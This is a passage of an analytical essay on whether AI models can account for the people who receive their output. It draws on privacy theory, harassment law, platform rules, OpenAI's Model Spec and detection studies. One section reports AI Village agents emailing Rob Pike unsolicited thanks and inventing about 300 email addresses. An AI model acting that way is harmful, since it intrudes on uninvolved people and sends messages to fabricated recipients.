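That norm belongs to a different view of privacy. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* quotes the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, who defined privacy as a limit on other people's access to someone through information, attention or physical proximity. Contextual integrity deals mainly with information. An unwanted video intrudes on its recipient by making her see something she wanted to avoid, even if it reveals nothing about her.

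Nissenbaum (1998) mentions a theorist who counts sexual harassment in public spaces and the public display of pornography as violations of privacy. A woman who has to walk past a pornographic poster has disclosed nothing, so the theorist must mean something other than a leak of personal information. Nissenbaum says that contextual integrity is not a full definition of privacy, so one can accept her theory and still recognise a separate interest in being left alone.

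The two will often agree, but an invented case shows how they can conflict. Leila's father has an inherited disease that no treatment can prevent, and he asks her to tell his other children. Her brother Tom has told the family he never wants to hear about any genetic risk he might carry. Leila asks an assistant to write him a kind and accurate message.

The flow is appropriate by the ordinary norms of families and medicine. The father is the subject and has agreed to it, Leila is a suitable person to pass on the news, and the news concerns Tom's own health. But Tom has asked not to know, and any message that tells him the news would go against that request, however it is worded.

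A defender of contextual integrity could add a transmission principle that such news should go only to relatives who are willing to hear it. The theory permits this because Nissenbaum puts no limit on the conditions that can serve as transmission principles. But the defender then needs evidence that families follow such a norm, because otherwise the new principle just restates Tom's interest in being left alone.

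The purposes of healthcare can help decide between the two. If doctors could treat the disease once they found it, the message might save Tom's life, which would be a strong reason to send it. Since they can't prevent it, he has less to gain medically and his wish should weigh more, although he may still need the information if he is planning to have children.

A recipient may also welcome a message that shares information inappropriately. Suppose that Leila's father is ill and wants only his children to know, but her cousin loves gossip and would be thrilled to hear all about it. An assistant that checked only whether a message would upset its recipient would write the one to the cousin.

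## How do harassment law and social media rules treat the recipient?

Contextual integrity is of limited use when a message hurts the person who receives it, but harassment law addresses that problem directly. American law has long restricted some of what people can say to someone who doesn't want to hear it, while mostly leaving them free to say the same things about that person to others. Social media companies make a similar distinction in their rules.

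### Speech to a person and speech about a person

In *One-to-One Speech vs. One-to-Many Speech, Criminal Harassment Laws, and "Cyberstalking"*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2013) defends the distinction between unwanted one-to-one speech and one-to-many speech. Unwanted one-to-one speech goes to a particular person who appears not to want it, either because she has told the speaker to stop or because the speaker is trying to annoy or offend her. Harassing phone calls are the standard example. One-to-many speech, such as a blog post or a picket sign, has an audience that probably includes some people willing to hear it.

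Volokh argues that restricting unwanted one-to-one speech does very little harm to public debate. Suppose a man phones his former wife every night to tell her she is selfish. He is unlikely to persuade or inform her, because she doesn't want to listen. If a court orders him to stop calling, he can still tell his friends what he thinks of her. Forbidding him to say it to anyone would spare her more distress, but it would also keep his opinion from people who might want to hear it.

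Volokh concedes that many people would be more upset by an insult published to others than by one sent only to them. His distinction between the two therefore depends on how much a restriction burdens everyone else, and it is a poor guide to how badly the recipient suffers.

One of Volokh's examples shows how speech to a person and speech about her can overlap. After a Buddhist group expelled William Cassidy, he posted about 8,000 tweets over several months, many insulting its leader, Alyce Zeoli. Federal prosecutors charged him with harassment, but a judge dismissed the case on free speech grounds. Volokh notes that Cassidy had apparently included Zeoli's username, which would have made the tweets appear in her notifications. One could therefore argue that he was writing to her as well as about her, but the prosecutors never did.

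Volokh also accepts that some people have to put up with unwanted messages. He cites an Iowa case in which the court protected a vulgar letter to a police officer because it was a protest against official action. He also worries that laws against messages sent with "intent to annoy" could cover an email telling a former friend how she hurt the writer. Colorado's Supreme Court had a similar concern in 2022, when it held that the words "intended to harass" made part of the state's harassment statute too broad. According to Middle Tennessee State University's guide to harassment law, the court reasoned that people often have legitimate reasons to keep annoying someone, such as getting a reply.

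Other scholars would let the law restrict more speech. Weinstein (2021), in *The Federal Cyberstalking Statute, Content Discrimination and the First Amendment*, disagrees with Volokh's view that the Constitution generally protects one-to-many online harassment.

### Why a householder won and a grieving father lost

The US Supreme Court has never explicitly adopted Volokh's distinction, but he finds clear support for it in *Rowan v. Post Office* (1970). Congress had passed a law in 1967 after annual complaints about offensive mail rose from 50,000 to 250,000. The law allowed a householder who received an advertisement he considered "erotically arousing or sexually provocative" to have the Post Office order the sender to mail him nothing more. Mail-order businesses sued, arguing that the law violated their right to communicate.

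The Supreme Court upheld the law and held that a mailer's right to communicate "must stop at the mailbox of an unreceptive addressee". The householder alone decided what was provocative and could block even a dry goods catalogue. An early version of the bill would have had the Post Office decide whether an advertisement was lewd, but Congress removed that provision to keep officials from acting as censors. A lower court had read the law as blocking only advertisements similar to the first one. The Supreme Court rejected this reading, partly because an official would have had to compare the advertisements. The order therefore stopped all of the sender's mail, including anything the householder might have liked.

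In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court considered a picket near the funeral of Matthew Snyder, a Marine who had died in Iraq. Fred Phelps and six other members of his Westboro Baptist Church had travelled to Maryland to hold it. They believed God was killing American soldiers to punish the country for tolerating homosexuality, and their signs included "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". They stood on public land about 1,000 feet from the funeral and followed police instructions. Matthew's father, Albert Snyder, saw only the tops of the signs as he drove past and read them that night on the television news. He testified that he could no longer think of his son without thinking of the picketing. A jury awarded him $10.9 million, which the trial judge reduced to $5 million.

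Eight of the nine justices sided with the church, so Snyder received no damages. They held that the signs mainly concerned public issues, even if one or two, such as "You're Going to Hell", were about the family. Westboro had been expressing these views long before it heard of the Snyders, and it had a right to picket where it did. The justices also feared that a jury deciding whether speech was "outrageous" might punish opinions it disliked. They refused to treat the father as a captive audience, meaning someone who can't reasonably avoid a message, because the picketers had stayed well away from the service.

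Albert Snyder's suffering was plainly worse than a householder's irritation at an unwanted catalogue, so the amount of harm can't explain why the law protected the householder and not Snyder. The advertisers in *Rowan* could still write to anyone who hadn't refused their mail, while damages against Westboro would have punished it for a message meant for the whole country. A householder could also stop the mail by refusing it, whatever it contained, whereas Snyder's claim depended on the words on the signs. The Court observed that people holding "God Loves You" signs in the same place would not have been liable.

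Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented alone, replied that Westboro had almost limitless other ways to spread its views. He argued that the church had personally attacked a private family at their most vulnerable, and that the attack contributed nothing to public debate. *Rowan* suggests that Albert Snyder would have had a stronger case if the church had emailed him the same slogans after he told it to stop.

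A few weeks after the funeral, one of the picketers also denounced the Snyders on Westboro's website, and the father found the post by searching for his son's name. The Supreme Court declined to consider the post, largely because he had barely mentioned it in his appeal. So the decision doesn't settle what happens when a bereaved relative comes across hurtful content online, as Zelda Williams did when someone showed her the fake recording of her father.

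### What the sender has to know

Over two years, Billy Raymond Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a musician who never replied. When she blocked him, he opened new accounts. Some messages were openly hostile, while others would have looked harmless on their own. A Colorado jury convicted him of stalking, but in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he was at least reckless. In a prosecution for threats, the state must now show that the speaker is aware that others could regard his words as threatening violence and "delivers them anyway", as quoted in Middle Tennessee State University's account of the ruling. It doesn't have to show that he wanted to frighten anyone.

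*The First Amendment Problem of Stalking* argues that the Court "decided an imaginary case", because prosecutors had dropped the threat charge before trial. The jury convicted Counterman of repeatedly contacting Whalen in a way that would cause a reasonable person serious emotional distress and did cause it in her. The article proposes requiring proof of some guilty state of mind for stalking, though not necessarily recklessness, and exempting speech on important public matters. It agrees with Justice Sonia Sotomayor that a law against repeated messages is less likely to catch an innocent speaker than a law against a single threat, because anyone can be misunderstood once.

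A fan who sent Zelda Williams one affectionate clip made no threat and didn't contact her repeatedly, so neither standard would make him a criminal. An assistant could still tell him that she has asked people to stop, and he could then no longer say he didn't know.

Britain gives the particular recipient more weight. In England and Wales, the Malicious Communications Act 1988 makes it an offence to send someone an indecent or grossly offensive message in order to cause distress or anxiety. In *Connolly v DPP* (2007), the High Court upheld the conviction of an anti-abortion campaigner who had posted photographs of aborted foetuses to pharmacies that sold the morning-after pill. Lord Justice Dyson suggested that a doctor who routinely performed abortions would be less likely to find such photographs grossly offensive. He thought a cabinet minister who had publicly supported abortion would also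 be in a different position from the pharmacy staff. By his reasoning, whether posting the same photograph is a crime could depend on who receives it.

Under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, someone who harasses one person on at least two occasions can be liable even if he only ought to have known that his conduct amounted to harassment, though he has a defence if the conduct was reasonable. By contrast, the British offence of sending flashing images to people with epilepsy requires an intention to harm.

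### What the platforms count as targeting

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so platforms can forbid speech that American courts would protect. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment*, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, protects everyone from unwanted contact that is repeated, sexually harassing, or sent to many people who didn't ask for it. It also forbids urging others to bully someone.

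Some of Meta's other protections depend on how well known the target is. Its public figures include state and national politicians, people with more than a million followers and people who receive substantial news coverage. A user may mock an adult public figure's illness in a post unless he purposefully exposes her to the post, for example by tagging her. Meta protects private people from such mockery even if nobody tags them.

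X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024) prohibits "malicious, unreciprocated targeting". Targeting can mean mentioning or tagging someone, sending a burst of posts, replying continuously with malicious content or running an account dedicated to harassing someone. X also bans encouraging others to join in. When deciding on a penalty, it considers whether the user used the target's full name or photo, so a post about someone can count as targeting even without a tag. Friends who insult each other by mutual consent don't break the rules.

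A moderator often can't tell from a post whether the person it targets minds. Meta therefore acts against some milder abuse of private adults, such as targeted cursing and negative claims about their character, only if the target reports it. The same applies to "unwanted manipulated imagery", which would include many AI pictures. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says software has more trouble detecting harassment than other violations because harassment is so personal. X sometimes needs to hear from the target before it acts. It always does when someone deliberately uses a transgender person's former name or the wrong pronouns, which X restricts only where local law requires it.

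Meta and X both forbid claims that victims of mass violence are actors, but neither policy has a general rule about what people may send to the bereaved. Relatives can act on behalf of the dead. Where Meta needs the target to confirm that a post is unwanted, it also accepts confirmation from an authorised representative, including when the target has died, though the policy doesn't cover people who died before 1900. X's *California Terms of Service Report* describes how families or legal representatives can request the removal of content showing a person at, just before or just after the moment of death. This wouldn't cover an AI clip of Robin Williams reading a bedtime story, because the clip doesn't show his death.

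These rules do little to protect Zelda Williams. If a hundred fans each send her one clip, she receives a hundred, but no single fan has contacted her repeatedly. X prohibits only malicious targeting, and most of the fans mean well. Meta's rule on manipulated imagery protects private people and some minors from pictures of themselves, but these clips show her famous father. Meta also acts against mass harassment through a person's inbox, but only if the messages are abusive or objectionable in themselves. She can block each sender, but usually only after the clip has arrived.

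### Which tests an assistant can apply before it writes

Four tests recur in these laws and policies, though few of the rules use all of them.

| Test | Examples in law | Examples on Meta and X |
|---|---|---|
| Directed at a person | Mail to an addressee in *Rowan* | Tagging someone or writing to her inbox |
| Unwanted | The householder's notice to the Post Office | A report from the target |
| Repeated | Stalking laws and the 1997 Act | Repeated contact or a burst of posts |
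| Without legitimate purpose | Some American harassment statutes, and the defence of reasonable conduct in the 1997 Act | Exceptions for posts that condemn harassment |

Suppose Owen asks an assistant to write a message to Priya, his former girlfriend. His request shows that the message is directed at a person. It may also show that the message is unwanted, if he mentions that she has blocked him or pastes in a reply telling him to stop. If he does neither, the assistant has little basis for judging whether she wants the message, because Priya can't notify it as a householder could notify the Post Office.

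Repetition is harder for an assistant to detect. A platform can count the messages Owen sends to Priya, but an assistant with no memory of earlier conversations may take his tenth message for his first. It would notice the repetition only if he asked for all ten in one conversation or complained that she had ignored the previous nine. An assistant that remembers every conversation would still miss the messages he wrote himself, unless he mentioned them.

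Owen's purpose is partly visible. If he has Priya's passport, he has a good reason to write to her once, even if she wants no contact. But people can disguise their purposes, and even courts with evidence from both sides can misjudge them. Volokh describes a Wisconsin case about someone who kept publicising a lawyer's suspension for defrauding a client. The court found no legitimate purpose, only hostility over a property deal in which the lawyer had outbid the speaker. But anyone thinking of hiring that lawyer would have wanted the information, whatever the speaker's motive.

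The target can't report a message that doesn't exist yet, so an assistant has to rely on what the user reveals or on an earlier public request, such as Zelda Williams's post.

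## What do AI companies' rules say about recipients?

Courts and platforms mostly deal with messages after they are sent, but an AI company can set rules for what its assistant does before then, when the assistant has only the user's request. OpenAI illustrates many of the rules in its Model Spec with sample requests, usually followed by both an acceptable and an unacceptable reply. In several samples from the 27 October 2025 version, the right reply depends on who will receive the result or what the user plans to do with it (OpenAI, 2025).

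The company has revised the document at least three times since. According to OpenAI's release notes, the 18 December 2025 update added principles for users aged 13 to 17, and the August 2026 update mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do. A larger revision on 29 October 2026 reorganised the text around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar" and the ranking of instructions by authority basically unchanged. The 2025 examples are therefore still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, though the company may have reworded any of them.

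### Political persuasion aimed at one person

OpenAI forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups, and users can't override this rule. Examples of forbidden content include a letter to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, and posts that use the economic worries of young British adults to stir up anti-government feeling. If a user asks for a letter that plays on "my neighbor John's insecurities" to turn him against the mayor, the assistant should decline and offer a letter that isn't aimed at anyone in particular. Content for a broad audience is acceptable unless it exploits the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate political views, so the assistant should write a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice in an election.

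An assistant could recognise the letter to John from its content alone, because the letter would have to mention his insecurities. A general speech about factory closures is harder to judge when the user means to send it to John, who has just lost his factory job. The rule covers content "specifically designed" to manipulate, so it would seem to permit a speech that the user wanted for a rally and later forwarded to John, but perhaps not an identical speech whose theme the user chose because of John's job.

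OpenAI applies the rule even when the recipient asks to be persuaded. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and wants the assistant to change his mind. The assistant should give him relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, without tailoring the persuasion to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the policy "by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate". The approved reply still suggests what he might look at "as a parent with young daughters", so relevant information can be hard to distinguish from tailored persuasion.

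### Insults that the recipient has asked for

OpenAI trusts users more when they ask to be insulted. In one example, a user says he is a short, balding computer science professor and asks for a roast. The approved reply jokes about his height and hairline, and a refusal counts as a violation. Yet a student could pretend to be the professor and email him the result. The assistant can't check who is asking in either case, but OpenAI accepts the professor's word and doesn't rely on the voter's, probably because a false claim does less damage when the request is for a roast. Users can also override the rule on abuse, which is a default, while the rule on political manipulation is fixed.

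Under that default, the assistant should avoid "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals" unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise in a context that doesn't violate other principles. The exception doesn't require the person giving the instruction to be the target. In OpenAI's example about a third person, a user complains that a coworker types slowly, and the assistant should sympathise without mocking the coworker. The user doesn't ask for mockery, so the example doesn't show what the assistant should do if asked for it.

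Another sample request comes from a pupil who likes to "taunt this kid at school for being gay" and has run out of ideas. The assistant should refuse and offer ways to get laughs without putting anyone down. This illustrates a separate rule against hateful content about protected groups, which users can't override. That rule presumably wouldn't apply if the pupil were taunting someone for being short. The professor's roast shows that jokes about height can be acceptable, at least when their target wants them. Most people would still expect the assistant to refuse the pupil, and it could treat the taunts as harassment, but the wording of the abuse default leaves some doubt.

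### A stated purpose can change the answer

In an example from OpenAI's rules, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The assistant should calculate it, about 4.2 cubic metres, and may add a note about safety. If the user says he wants the figure so that he can buy enough explosives, the assistant should refuse, even though anyone with a calculator could work it out. OpenAI also counts it as a violation to refuse to help with the bomb but then give the formula for the volume of a sphere. It reasons that helping someone who has stated an illicit purpose would be "an implicit endorsement" of it.

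OpenAI therefore already judges more than content, since the same number is acceptable in one conversation and forbidden in another. The rule also protects some recipients. If Owen asks for a message to his former girlfriend, Priya, and says he wants to frighten her into withdrawing a police complaint, the assistant should refuse even if the message he wants sounds polite. But the rule applies only when the user reveals an illicit purpose, so it doesn't cover a fan who sends Zelda Williams a video of her father because he thinks she will love it.

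When the user's purpose is unclear, the assistant should usually assume good intentions and help. It should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" to decide whether to refuse. Asking the user with the geometry question whether he plans to build a bomb would break this rule. The question would insult most people asked it, and a bomb-maker could lie.

The assistant can still ask questions for other reasons. OpenAI encourages questions when an instruction is ambiguous or when a misunderstanding could have serious consequences. If a user wants a video for a bereaved friend, the assistant could ask what the friend would like to see in it. Asking whether the friend wants a video at all is less clearly acceptable. That question is about the friend's wishes, not the user's intent, but if the assistant would refuse based on the answer, it comes close to the kind of screening that OpenAI rules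 out.

### Other people whom the assistant should consider

One of OpenAI's examples goes further than its rules on insults because it concerns a recipient whom nobody has mentioned. A user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. The assistant should say that some people believe in her and some don't, and that what matters is the feeling of finding a surprise under the pillow. OpenAI counts answering "no" as a violation, even though it is correct, partly because the user might be a parent listening with a child. This is the stronger form of recipient-aware judgment, in which the assistant infers a likely recipient. A wrong guess does little harm here, since an adult who wanted a plain answer can ask again. It would do more harm if it led the assistant to refuse to help someone with a memorial video.

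OpenAI also tells the assistant to consider the plausible preferences of third parties, but only as a guide to what an instruction means. If a user asks for "something about Dad" to send to a grieving sister, the sister's likely feelings can help the assistant choose between a funny clip and a quiet one, but they don't by themselves give it grounds to refuse. OpenAI says the assistant should never refuse a request unless OpenAI's rules require it to, and should not enforce morality.

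The rules for agents give more weight to people outside the conversation. OpenAI lists sending an email among the side effects that an agent should minimise, and tells it to prefer methods that cause little disruption to both users and "non-users". Before an agent sends private information to an outside party, it should assess whether the recipient is trustworthy and whether the disclosure is reasonable. Nissenbaum would recognise this as a check on whether a flow of information is appropriate. The check would help keep Maya's diagnosis from her employer, but it wouldn't protect a recipient from an unwanted message that contains no private information.

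An example about fairness shows a limit on how far the assistant should adapt to people. A user asks it to score a proof of the Pythagorean theorem by a student named Mike, then submits the same proof under the name Maria. The assistant must give both submissions the same score. OpenAI's principle is to consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details, and a recipient-aware assistant would need to do the same. It could treat two bereaved daughters differently because one has asked people to stop sending videos, but not because they belong to different ethnic groups.

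### Misuse after the assistant has finished

OpenAI's usage policies forbid spam and scams, but the company says such violations are hard to address through the model's behaviour "because they are about how content is used after it is generated". A scammer's request for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, for example, may be identical to a plumber's. OpenAI doesn't expect the model to prevent most of these violations and deals with them mainly at system level, where it can monitor accounts, block requests and respond to reports.

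OpenAI takes a similar view of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. It says the assistant should describe some common ones, although a thief could pose as a shopkeeper to get the list. OpenAI regards that deception as human misuse, not a failure by the model, and may act against the thief's account.

System-level controls suit spam because a provider can notice when one account produces thousands of similar messages. They are much less suited to a single video sent to a grieving relative, which produces no such pattern. OpenAI's remark is about misuse such as spamming and scamming, so it doesn't establish who should deal with a well-meant video that hurts its recipient.

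OpenAI also lets the assistant translate, summarise or correct restricted or sensitive material that the user supplies, even when it would not write that material from scratch. In one example, a user uploads an alumni directory and gets back a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the material, so transforming it adds very little risk. This reasoning is persuasive about what the user knows, but less so about how a recipient will be affected. A woman who reads only English may not understand an insult in Portuguese until an assistant translates it for her. The exception doesn't override OpenAI's other policies, and it covers information but not actions, so it wouldn't by itself allow an agent to send her the translation.

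### What changed in October 2026

The newest Model Spec seems to give an assistant more reason to think about recipients. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The spec's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

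Two of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec could apply to someone who never uses the assistant. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what the model does, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social norms. A woman who receives an AI-generated video of her dead father is surely one of those people. But these values are too broad to settle how much her distress should count against the user's wishes.

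A passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new text suggests that the user will usually prevail. OpenAI says that someone might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email, and that the model can raise such considerations and help the user think. But the model should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". The passage justifies warning Owen before he sends Priya an angry message, but OpenAI's reason is that he might regret it, and Priya benefits only if he changes his mind.

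Other changes may leave recipients less protected. OpenAI moved its guidance on controlling side effects, such as those of sending an email, from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz dislikes this change but concedes that it may make no practical difference, given what users could already do. He also regrets the removal of material on kindness and loving humanity, which OpenAI described as retiring style guidance.

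In the 2025 version, OpenAI told the assistant to assume that users have a weak preference for kindness unless it had evidence otherwise. This gave the assistant a good reason to tell a fan that Zelda Williams had asked people to stop, since a kind fan would want to know. If OpenAI has dropped that assumption, the reason would have to come from the broader value of care.

Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. A difficult example about recipients would involve a well-meaning user asking for pleasant content that is likely to hurt the person who gets it.

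### Rules or character

Anthropic's comparable document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Anthropic published it on 21 January 2026 and listed several Claude models among its authors. The document has a crucial role in training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action, and thinks OpenAI's latest revision increased the difference.

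If he is right, the two approaches have different weaknesses. OpenAI's rule about John's insecurities makes the assistant's answer fairly predictable, but no list of rules can cover every kind of recipient who might be hurt. A model with a considerate character might take a daughter's bereavement into account even if nobody had written a rule about it, but users would find it harder to predict what the model would do and might disagree with its idea of consideration.

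OpenAI defends written rules partly because an assistant sees little of the user's situation. Specific guidance makes its responses to similar requests more consistent and lets people outside the company debate the boundaries. The company argues that an instruction only to "be helpful and safe" would leave the model to decide what to refuse. OpenAI doesn't claim that rules are enough, and expects more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on skills such as reasoning well about human values in context.

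### One request under OpenAI's rules

Peter wants to comfort his niece Clara, the daughter of his late brother, Martin. She has avoided even photographs of her father since the funeral. Peter tells an assistant about Martin's death and writes, "Make a video of her late father that I can send her." He says the video is for Clara and that he wants to send it to her, but he doesn't mention that she avoids photographs of her father.

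Under the October 2025 provisions on politics, abuse and illicit behaviour, the assistant has no reason to refuse, though one more sentence from Peter could change that. It should assume Peter means well, and it shouldn't question him about his motives to decide whether he deserves help. A separate rule about using a real person's likeness might still prevent the video, but that rule would apply whoever received it.

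| What Peter adds | What the 2025 provisions settle | What they leave to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| "She asked me for it." | The assistant should generally believe him | How much weight to give a claim it can't check |
| "Have him beg her to vote against the mayor." | It should refuse to make a political appeal aimed at Clara | Whether to offer a video without the appeal |
| "I want to scare her into signing over the house." | It should refuse, because he has stated an illicit purpose | Whether to say anything about the dispute |
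| "She can't bear to look at pictures of him." | It should help Peter pursue his aim of comforting her | Whether to warn him, suggest something else or decline |
| "Email it to her when it's done." | Sending is a side effect that needs extra care | Whether to show him the video before sending it |

In the sentence about the pictures, Peter tells the assistant exactly why Clara might suffer, so it tests the weaker form of recipient-aware judgment. OpenAI allows the assistant to push back politely when a request conflicts with the user's own interests, but the assistant should respect the user's final decision. Peter wants to comfort Clara and the video would probably upset her, so the assistant could point this out and suggest a letter with a few of his memories of Martin. If he still wanted the video, the 2025 text would give the assistant little basis for refusing. The 2026 version includes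 the value of care, which might provide a basis, depending on how OpenAI applies it.

The assistant would have a harder decision if Peter wrote, "I know she'll hate it, and that's why I want it." Upsetting a niece once is not necessarily illegal, so the rule on illicit behaviour may not apply. The assistant also could not appeal to a wish to comfort her. The default against harassment favours refusal, but a user can override it with an explicit instruction, and Peter would arguably have given one.

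## Can an assistant tell who will receive the content?

Peter told the assistant that his video was for Clara, but users often reveal less, and the assistant never sees the content delivered. It needs to know who will receive the content and whether it would hurt them. It may have no evidence about the harm even if it has excellent evidence about who the recipient is.

### An address in a tool call

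An agent that sends a message itself has to enter an address, which is the best evidence of delivery. At Christmas 2025, AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, gave its agents the goal "Do random acts of kindness". Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's logs to reconstruct what one agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, did. It found an address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, in the public record of a code change. It checked the "To" field, typed six paragraphs of thanks, and confirmed that the number of sent messages had risen from 58 to 59. Pike wrote on Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

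The agent sent a friendly message to the right man, but it couldn't tell from his address whether he wanted to hear from a machine. People misjudged this too. AI Village co-creator Adam Binksmith said the reaction was more negative than the team would have predicted. The team then told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails.

An address can also be wrong. In an earlier two-week period, AI Village's agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and they had invented most of the addresses. People make simpler mistakes, such as accepting the wrong name when their email program autocompletes it. Misdirected emails made up 21% of the data security incidents reported to Britain's Information Commissioner's Office in the last quarter of 2024, according to Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025). A year later, they were the most common of the 61 breaches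 counted by Guernsey's regulator, the ODPA, in *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025*. These figures cover only reported breaches, so they don't show how often people misdirect emails. An agent could easily pick the wrong person too, if Anna tells it to send her father's video to Ben and she has two Bens in her contacts.

Even a correct address may not identify one reader. A carer may open Ruth's email for her, and a family's shared inbox has several readers. Some agents also work through websites. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* describes an agent that can shop, book travel and make dinner reservations on sites where the user is logged in, and that shares necessary information with third parties. If the agent types a note into a restaurant's booking form, it may be unable to tell who will read the note.

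### A stated plan

A user who writes "I'm sending this to Clara on Sunday" has told the assistant who will receive the content and when. The assistant can't check this, and the plan may change. The user might show the content to someone else first and then decide not to send it.

People also leave things out without meaning to. *PersonaMail* (2026), which presents an email-writing tool, reports that people had trouble putting into words the finer points of what they wanted to say. They may find it equally hard to describe a relationship, or may not think to mention something they have known for years. Peter may not even know that Clara avoids photographs of her father.

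The assistant then has to understand the plan. Hussain and colleagues asked eight open models to name the recipient in 97 invented scenarios about sharing other people's data. The six larger models were right 71–89% of the time, while the two smallest were right only about 40% of the time. All eight date from 2024 and are far weaker than current assistants, so the result is mainly a reason for caution about very small models.

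### The form of the request

If the user doesn't say what they plan to do with the content, the wording may still suggest who will receive it. A birthday poem that begins "You daft old man" is presumably for an old man. A request to "write to my sister" includes the recipient's relationship to the user. If the user pastes a message and asks for a reply, the reply will probably go to the message's sender.

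Each of these can mislead. Songs and novels often use "you" without being meant for a particular person. A woman who asks for a letter telling her father she forgives him may plan to read it at his grave, in which case she is the only recipient. "My ex" could refer to a friend who shares custody of the user's child, or to someone who has a court order against the user.

Some evidence suggests that models pick up what users only imply. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote messages in which someone shares a thing they have made. In some messages it was a birthday present for the person's mother, which suggests they want appreciation, and in others it was going in a portfolio, which suggests they want criticism. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell the two kinds of message apart. Its accuracy was 87–95% across six small open models,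 compared with 65% for a classifier that used only the words in the messages.

However, a model may detect what a user wants and still not act on it. When people made clear that they wanted recognition, three of the six models offered unrequested feedback in 35–43% of replies. Because Kwon studied what users want from the assistant, not who will receive its output, the experiment suggests only that a model could detect an implied recipient and that it might still not respond suitably.

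### Earlier turns in the conversation

Suppose Owen spends twenty minutes complaining about Priya, then pastes in a paragraph and writes, "Make this sharper." He names nobody in that message, but Priya is the likely recipient given the conversation. The assistant could still be wrong, because Owen may have moved on to a complaint about his broadband.

Even a full record of a conversation doesn't make hostility easy to recognise. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) used 80,053 Instagram direct messages donated by 26 adolescents aged 12 to 18, some of whom had risk factors for suicide. Human labellers read a sample of the messages, each with the ten before it, and decided which were harassment. Pairs of labellers agreed on 97.2% of them, mainly because nearly all were harmless. Cohen's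 kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.11.

The researchers then tested a language model on 7,525 messages from people other than the donors, 40 of which were harassment. The model read each message along with the 50 before it, then rechecked those it had initially flagged. Its accuracy was 98%, but a program that labeled every message harmless would have scored 99.5%. The model found 24 of the 40 harassing messages and wrongly flagged 109 others, so only 18% of the messages it flagged were harassment. It tended to miss indirect hostility, such as a remark that all of someone's pictures were hideous.

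It is hard to tell how much the context helped. Lu and colleagues' labellers found many messages impossible to judge in isolation, and the model did better than two baselines that lacked the conversation: a standard toxicity classifier, which found 13 of the 40 messages, and a combination of 30 older classifiers, which found 16. The model's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.28, compared with 0.14 and 0.23 for the baselines. But Lu and colleagues didn't run the same model without the earlier messages, so the gain may have come from a better model rather than the context. They also refined their prompts using results on these same messages, which may have inflated the model's score.

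The recipients in these chats were known, but it was hard to distinguish abuse from joking or ordinary conflict among teenagers who knew each other. An assistant drafting Owen's message usually has less context, because it sees only what he pastes in. The study also counted insults about people outside the chat, so it measured general hostility more than harm to a recipient.

### Earlier conversations

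Some assistants can use information from previous conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If a man talked last week about hurting his former wife and asks today when a certain school finishes for the day, a summary could greatly change how the assistant interprets his question.

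OpenAI evaluated the changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, counting how often the model gave the intended safe response.

| Test | Harm to others | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 16% improvement | 50% improvement |
| Several conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | 52% improvement | 39% improvement |

GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so if the 52% is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, for example, or from 60% to 91%. In more than 4,000 evaluations by the company, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error could matter a great deal if a summary confused the person making a threat with the person receiving it. In ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies with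 and without the summaries.

These evaluations test whether ChatGPT recognises dangerous intent, not whether it can tell who will receive its output. A fan making a video for Zelda Williams would show no sign of wanting to hurt anyone, however many conversations the assistant remembered. A note that Clara avoids pictures of her father could have the same form as a safety summary, but OpenAI limits those summaries to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and says they are not a general memory.

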